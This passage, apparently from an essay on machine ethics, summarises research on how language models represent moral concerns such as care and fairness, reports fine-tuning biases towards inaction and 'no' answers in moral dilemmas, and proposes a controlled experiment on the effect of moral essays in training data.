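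Researchers can separate the effects of a model's initial training from those of its later training when a developer releases both the base and finished versions. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared both versions of seven models in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They averaged the numerical activity inside each model as it processed scenarios about care, then subtracted the average for scenarios about other things. The difference is a direction inside the model that corresponds to care. They did the same for fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern.

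The researchers report that models already distinguish these concerns after pretraining, in a way that fits human judgments, and that later training selectively changes how the concerns are represented. Pushing a model's activity along a direction that represents one of them shifted its answers predictably, so these directions affect what the model produces. This is good evidence that text alone can teach a model to tell cruelty from disloyalty. Representing a moral concern is necessary for judging well, but it is far from sufficient, since Stringfellow, who defended slavery, could tell the two apart as well as Grimké, who opposed it.

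Later training can also introduce biases. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared models with people on moral dilemmas and found that the models preferred doing nothing over acting more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", however the researchers worded the question. Such a model might advise against reporting a friend who is cheating on her taxes, but also advise against keeping quiet if the question is put that way. After comparing models with and without fine-tuning, the researchers concluded that both biases likely came from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. The moral essays in the pretraining data are therefore probably not the cause.

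None of these studies isolates the effect of careful moral writing from that of everything else in a model's training data. To do that, researchers could train one model on a collection that includes thousands of careful moral essays and another on the same collection without them, give both the same later training, and compare their verdicts on cases the essays don't discuss. Training a third model on equally fluent but carelessly argued essays would separate the effect of good argument from that of good prose. Betz and Richardson could come closer to such control because their simulated authors wrote every sentence in their models' training data.
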